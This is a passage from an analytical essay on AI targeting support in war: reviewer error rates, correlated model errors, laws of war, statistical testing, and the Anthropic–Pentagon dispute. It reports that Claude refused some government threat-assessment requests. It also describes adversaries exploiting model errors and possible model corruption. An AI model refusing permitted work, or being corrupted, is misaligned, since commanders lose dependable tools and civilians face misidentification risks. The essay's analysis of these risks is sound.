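| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |

Better software may bring less benefit than its makers expect if it also makes reviewers less careful. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about one nomination in 20 is wrong. At 1 per cent, it is one in 100, and a reviewer who has just approved 99 good nominations may not look hard at the next. If reviewers then caught only 20 per cent of errors instead of 80 per cent, wrong approvals would fall only from ten to eight per 1,000 nominations, even though the software made a fifth as many errors.

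The share of errors caught is also an incomplete measure, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every nomination. Testers would have to report it alongside the number of good nominations the reviewer rejects.

Reviewers need time to catch errors. If 20 reviewers had each worked 12 hours on the first day of the war in Iran, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of the 1,000 or so targets that American forces reportedly struck. That could be enough to open a cited report, but probably not to request and study a new photograph. Spending an hour on each target would have required more than 80 reviewers working the same hours.

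Planners may have reviewed many of these targets before the war, when they had more time. But a building's use can change between the review and the strike, so planners would have to check again when they have the least time. Checking only for changes since the last review would be faster than a full review, provided the databases record when someone last confirmed each entry.

### Why a second check may repeat the error

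Adding another reviewer or another model gives less protection if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the first reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, missing ten. A second reviewer who independently caught 80 per cent of errors would reduce the error rate to 0.2 per cent. But if all ten missed errors came from outdated records, a second reviewer with the same files would probably approve them all, and the error rate would stay at 1 per cent.

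Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. Suppose two models each wrongly identify 50 of 1,000 buildings. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only two or three buildings on average. But if half of the first model's errors came from old reports that the second model also received and repeated, both would be wrong about at least 25 buildings, roughly ten times as many. A reviewer shown only "two models agree" could not tell these cases apart.

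Two models can make the same error even when they are given different documents. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, so a false claim that appears on many web pages can end up in several models. Some products with different names also run on the same model. A former senior US official told CNN that internal government tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Business Today. An analyst who checks a commercial chatbot's answer with a government one may therefore be asking almost the same model twice.

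An opinion piece summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and other agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models and similar data, so several assessments could agree because they share an origin. This is a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible because officials have long treated agreement between agencies as a sign of reliability.

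A different model can still help when both models answer from memory, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues. It helps less when the error comes from a document that both receive.

A second model is a weaker check when it receives the first model's conclusion. An instruction such as "Check this report on nuclear components" already contains the identification, so the model may review the report's wording instead of questioning the identification. A better check would give the second model only the cargo manifest, ask what the goods could be used for, and then compare the two models' answers. Human reviewers could likewise write down their own identification before seeing the software's. This takes longer than approving a finished file, which is one reason an organisation under pressure might skip it.

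Independent evidence helps more than another opinion about the same evidence. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, urges intelligence services to keep their traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. Another source might have been the exporter's records or a port inspection in the case of the ship, and a photograph of the playground in the case of Minab.

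### Whether human approval is enough

Human reviewers can do things that the software cannot. An officer may know that a unit has moved, telephone the analyst who wrote a report, or refuse a strike because the evidence seems weak. Removing human approval would remove the chance for such intervention, which worked in the ship case, where humans cancelled the boarding.

The claim that human approval is sufficient is much stronger, and the Minab strike is evidence against it. If Cooper's statement and the preliminary findings are both correct, people approved a strike on a school based on outdated information. This intelligence failure could have happened without AI, which is a good reason not to blame a language model for the deaths. It still shows a weakness in human approval, because reviewers of AI outputs may have to rely on the same databases, and an approval process that misses an old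 error in a record will also miss it when a model repeats it.

Shanahan's demand suggests that a better defence is to require a human to verify each target, not merely approve it. Verification requires evidence that did not come from the system, enough time to examine it, and an officer who can stop the strike without having to prove that the software is wrong. Existing practice may fall short of this. According to Hindustan Times, a source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. A report quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* warns that commanders who are supposed to confirm AI-generated targets independently may become too willing to defer to them. Israeli officers described minimal checks of the names Lavender produced.

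An armed force could support its claim that human approval is a sufficient safeguard by publishing how many wrong nominations its reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject. No armed force appears to have done so for a system now in use. Without the first number, human approval does not show whether a reviewer leaves 10 or 40 wrong targets in 1,000.

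## What testing and the laws of war require of an uncertain system

The laws of war place duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and do not set an acceptable error rate for targeting software. The legal importance of a model's uncertainty therefore depends on what those people know, what they check and what they do when in doubt.

### The rules and the states they bind

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest statement of the rules. Its basic rule, distinction, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".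 A barracks that the army has permanently abandoned may no longer qualify.

Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

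In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The treaty therefore did not bind American or Iranian forces in the 2026 war. Customary law binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, and the United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom. In its 2015 law-of-war manual, the Pentagon denied that custom also required presuming that people and objects are protected, but in a 2023 revision it told commanders to presume this unless the available information indicates otherwise.

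### What a commander has to know

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, with Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as examples. For a suspected militant, a commander would have to know who counts as a lawful target, whether this man is one, and whether he is the man in the house. More data can help answer the last two questions, but lawyers have to answer the first before anyone can measure the software's accuracy.

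The presumptions apply only if somebody is in doubt, and the treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that the presumption for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. A confidence score cannot settle whether there is enough doubt, because it may not match how often the model is right. The problem is worse when the software does not show its uncertainty, because an officer who sees only one fluent answer may never be in doubt. If a language model answers "command post" in seven runs and "school" in three, seeing all ten answers would give the officer a reason to presume that the building is a school.

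Proportionality requires an estimate of civilian harm. Suppose a building is empty on nine nights out of ten, and 30 people sleep there on the tenth. A model that predicts the average, three civilians, is wrong every night. The commander needs to know how many people are there tonight, or at least that the estimate could be 27 too low. A model cannot determine whether that harm would be excessive, because that depends on how much weight the commander gives to lives and to military advantage.

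The duty to verify covers only what is feasible, a limit Queguiner discusses in a review of the rules on precautions. In a declaration reproduced by WIPO, Algeria interprets "feasible" according to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. This protects a commander who reasonably relied on information that later proved false. But better software can make more checks feasible. If a program can search every intelligence database for signs of a school in ten seconds, a commander has little excuse for not doing so.

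Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot excuse failing to take precautions by citing a lack of time that it deliberately created. The argument is convincing for planned strikes on buildings, because a headquarters that cannot check 1,000 targets in a day can attack fewer. It is less convincing for strikes on a launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy sets the deadline.

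### The argument that opaque systems cannot lawfully inform attacks

Human Rights Watch also argues that fielding a system with insufficient understanding of its behaviour precludes compliance with the law. Set out in full, an argument of this kind has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who plan or order an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target.
2. If they rely on a system's output, they must be able to judge whether that output is right.
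3. They cannot judge this without understanding how the system produced the output.
4. Nobody understands how large learned models produce their outputs.
5. Therefore, the outputs of such models cannot lawfully inform an attack.

Premise 1 comes almost word for word from the treaty, and premise 2 follows from it if the output is part of the verification. Premise 4 is broadly true. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many parts for anyone to examine, from systems that are opaque in principle. They put language models in both groups. A post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise says it is impossible to properly understand such systems' decisions. This may be too strong, since researchers can answer some narrow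 questions about a model. But no available method gives officers a short and complete explanation of an output.

Premise 3 is the weak one. An analyst who gets an anonymous tip about a weapons store does not need to know how the informant found out, because she can send a drone to look. Wood and Rebera give a similar example, in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat and a guard sees from the video that the person has no weapon. The guard can recognize the mistake without knowing why the software made it.

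The conclusion is too broad. An opaque model can lawfully suggest where to look, provided that other evidence establishes what is there. The argument still holds when no such evidence exists or nobody has time to examine it. If the only basis for bombing a man's home is a militant score, an officer who does not know how the software reached it cannot verify the target. The number of lawful uses therefore depends on how many outputs people can check independently, and it is much easier to check whether an object is a tank than whether a person belongs to an armed group.

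### Testing instead of explanation

Medicine suggests another way to reject premise 3. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could use both drugs responsibly because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. A plausible explanation can also support a bad treatment. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer returns, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, an armed force should ask how often a system is right, and restrict it to tasks on which it has passed realistic tests.

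The reply shows that explanation is not always necessary, but it sets a demanding standard, because a test supports using a system only for the kind of decision tested. One hospital model correctly ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, but their risk was lower only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The model could predict deaths under existing care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. A targeting model trained on past nominations might similarly learn which buildings officers approved. Testers who compared it with the approval records would find it accurate, even if the officers had often been wrong.

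Trials are also harder to run in war than in medicine. A hospital can follow patients and record who recovers, but investigators may be unable to reach the site of a strike, and nobody may ever learn what was in the buildings that reviewers rejected as targets. An enemy can change its behaviour once a trial has shown what works against it, which most diseases do not do.

Testing and explanation can be used together, however. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system and make teams of doctors and software more accurate. Experiments on automation bias suggest caution, since explanations can also make people accept wrong advice. Testers would have to measure which effect is larger for a particular system and its users.

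### The opacity of human judgement

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, observes that people are opaque too. A commander trusts a good analyst without being able to inspect her reasoning, and her own account of it may be wrong. If opacity alone made a judgement unlawful, commanders could not lawfully rely on human analysts either.

This is a good answer to the general claim that lawful judgement requires transparency, but it does not show that a model deserves the same trust as an analyst. A commander can ask the analyst what she saw, send her back to look for contrary evidence, and hold her responsible if she invented a source. A commander can also question a language model, but cannot hold it responsible, and the reasons it generates may leave out what determined its answer. Networked systems can also repeat one failure across many combat platforms, as Wood notes. If one analyst in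 a hundred confuses clinics with command posts, the other 99 may catch the error, but a hundred headquarters that use the same model may all make it on the same day.

### Handlers who learn a system's limits

Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat combat dogs. A dog handler does not know what happens in the dog's brain, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for deciding when to release it. Wood would have a system's handlers take part in its training, try to trick or break it, accompany it on operations and help investigate its failures. Wood and Rebera add that good judgement includes sensitivity to circumstances that no rule book can fully capture. For example, a handler might distrust a correct label because the people in the picture are behaving strangely.

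The proposal has practical advantages. It makes a named person responsible for each system, and deliberate attempts to break the system will expose some failures before it is used in war. But Wood describes the proposal as a sketch, and neither paper tests whether handlers can predict a model's errors. A dog may growl or hesitate before it misbehaves, but a language model may give no such warning, because its false sentences can look just like true ones. Intuition also depends on feedback, and a handler who rarely learns which nominations were wrong may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

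Commercial language models are a poor fit for the proposal. Soldiers do not take part in training Grok or Claude, and the developer may change the model at any time. An operator who had learned Claude's weaknesses would have had to learn those of a new model when the Pentagon replaced it. A former senior military official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* said that companies probably had only one or two people on site to help users, if any, and that adopting these tools was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government".

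Wood also accepts that using an egregiously unpredictable system would be impermissible, because soldiers could not control its effects. Critics of opaque systems could endorse this limit, so the disagreement is partly about whether tests and experience can make a given system predictable enough.

### What a successful test proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is

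(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen only 4.9 per cent of the time. Testers who see such a run can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The general upper limit after n trials without a failure is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so dividing the limit by ten takes ten times as many trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
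|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To show that a system makes no more than one wrong nomination in 1,000, a force would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, each on a case where someone has confirmed the correct answer.

Confidence of 95 per cent means that a system whose error rate was at the limit would pass the test by luck at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough. If 20 companies each submitted a system with an error rate of 1 per cent, about one of the systems would complete 300 trials without a failure.

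The result is also an average over the cases in the test. If 2 per cent of 300 test buildings are hospitals, the test includes only six. Even if the system identifies all six correctly, testers cannot rule out an error rate of 39 per cent for hospitals. To show that it misidentifies fewer than 1 per cent of hospitals, they would need about 300 hospitals, and would have to search for them or draw about 15,000 buildings at random.

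Repeated trials may not be independent. If testers show the model 30 buildings ten times each, they get 300 answers but have tested only 30 buildings. If the model makes no errors and always repeats its answer for a given building, the test would show an error rate below 10 per cent, not below 1 per cent. The confirmed labels can also be wrong. If testers had taken their labels from the outdated record on the school in Minab, they would have scored "military" as a correct answer.

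### New prompts, updates and enemies

A test result applies to the system as tested, which for a language model includes the prompt. If testers used one template but analysts type their own questions, the 300 trials are weak evidence about the answers analysts will get. Testers could instead draw wordings at random from those analysts use. The result would then be an average failure rate across wordings, and a particular wording could still fail often. Testing each of five templates separately to the same standard would take about 1,500 trials.

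An update weakens the result further, because a new version may fail on cases that the old one got right. Checking 3,000 trials takes 1,000 hours if a person needs 20 minutes to compare each answer with the evidence. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain models within weeks or months, which can leave too little time to review one version before the next replaces it. Rerunning the old cases takes less time because their correct answers are already recorded. But if developers have seen those cases, they may have adjusted the new version to pass them, and it may do worse on others.

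An adapting enemy breaks the assumption that future cases resemble those in the test. Suppose a model wrongly identifies every greenhouse with a generator beside it as a command post, and such greenhouses make up 0.5 per cent of sites. A random test sample of 300 sites has a 22 per cent chance of containing none, so the model could pass without the error appearing. If the enemy discovers the error, it can put generators beside greenhouses until such greenhouses make up a fifth of the sites the model examines. The error rate is then at least 20 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

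Deliberate attacks during testing can find some of these weaknesses, but they do not give an error rate for the next war, because nobody knows how often an enemy will use each trick. An armed force can reduce this problem by continuing to check a random sample of outputs after deployment. The sample has to include target nominations that reviewers had no reason to doubt, or the check will miss the most convincing errors.

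### Comparing AI with human error

Supporters of AI in targeting can reply that people also make mistakes, and that rejecting software with a lower error rate would lead to more deaths. On 29 August 2021, for example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American personnel had followed the car of one victim, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours because they believed he was preparing an attack on the airport. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. Public accounts attribute the misidentification to people rather than software.

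The strike shows that hours of video and several human observers do not guarantee a correct identification. A program that listed innocent explanations for each stop Ahmadi made might have helped, but one asked to find suspicious stops might have made the observers more certain. A single human failure cannot show which of these systems, if any, would have done better.

A fair comparison between AI and people requires a human error rate, which armed forces do not publish. Calculating one would require the number of possible targets people assessed without AI, including those they rejected, and the number they got wrong. Investigators examine only some strikes, and the mistaken strikes they never examine make the human record look better than it is. The comparison must also use equally hard cases. If people assess ambiguous buildings and software assesses parked tanks, the software could make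 fewer errors without being better at the task.

Researchers would also need about 2,300 confirmed cases each for humans and software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a human error rate of 2 per cent and a software error rate of 1 per cent. They would need fewer if both judged the same cases. No public comparison appears to meet this standard.

Because people approve the strikes, commanders need a comparison of teams with and without the software, given the same time and evidence, as well as a comparison of the software with people. Researchers would also have to measure the severity of errors, because a team that made half as many mistakes could still kill more civilians if more of its mistakes were strikes on schools.

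Even convincing evidence that software makes fewer errors than people would not replace the duty to verify. If software misidentifies 1 per cent of buildings and people misidentify 2 per cent, the law still requires a human check of the software's output when that check is feasible and would catch some of the errors. The software's lower error rate is a much stronger reason to use it alongside human verification than to do without human verification.

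### US policy and CSET's proposals

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Wood notes, it also calls for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology but does not explain how they should acquire it. The directive requires realistic testing, and retesting after a system changes, which addresses the problem of updates at least on paper.

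One weakness of the directive is that it covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends a building to an officer, who then sends an aircraft. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons because bias, errors and speed can distort human oversight before anyone fires. The directive also leaves open what counts as "appropriate", so a commander could claim to comply with either two minutes or two hours of review.

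In a summary published by the Royal Australian Air Force, experts warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, test facilities and evaluation processes to verify fast-changing AI systems independently. Without that capacity, it has to rely more on developers' tests, which may not cover military tasks.

Georgetown's CSET recommends five measures for commanders who use AI decision-support systems:

- Set the time, place and context in which units may use the system, and adapt its settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change.
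- Train operators, and require those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination.
- Certify units regularly and share performance data with specialists.
- Appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit to spread knowledge and report incidents.
- Record flaws in the system, mistakes by users and the harm they cause.

Limits on when and where a system is used would keep it closer to the conditions it was tested in. Regular certification would help after updates if each new version triggered it, rather than units waiting for the next scheduled date. The records could supply some of the data that comparisons with human error lack, but only if units also counted correct outputs, because an error rate can't be calculated from failures alone. None of the five sets a maximum error rate, so a commander would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

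CSET also warns that training and testing cannot remove all uncertainty. No amount of data would let a commander predict the enemy's next move with certainty, and data on combat are scarce. Predictions of human behaviour therefore deserve less trust than predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the reliability of language models became part of a legal dispute. Anthropic refused to authorise Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement.

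Anthropic was also concerned about decision support. An Anthropic official quoted by Washington Technology said the chief worry was that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company could not see how the military was using Claude, and learned only afterwards that it had helped to plan the American raid on Venezuela on 3 January. A developer in that position cannot test the real prompts or find out which answers were wrong. But a lack of validation is not evidence of a high error rate, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for target lists that would support its position.

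The Pentagon worried that Claude would fail when commanders needed it. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on a podcast in March that he feared depending on a single tool. He mentioned that a rogue developer might corrupt the model, and that models can hallucinate or not follow instructions.

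Refusals are a legitimate reliability concern because they can endanger soldiers by delaying an urgent warning. This concern differs from Anthropic's because an officer can see a refusal and turn to another tool or a colleague, whereas a false identification may go unnoticed until after the strike. Removing restrictions might reduce refusals without making the system's answers more accurate, and it could add wrong answers if some refusals were due to uncertainty.

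On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held them irrelevant under the statute. Anthropic disagreed and pointed to a ruling by a federal judge in California that a parallel designation was unlawful under a different law. The appeals court's reasoning concerned whether Claude would perform a task on request and did not address how often it would do so correctly.
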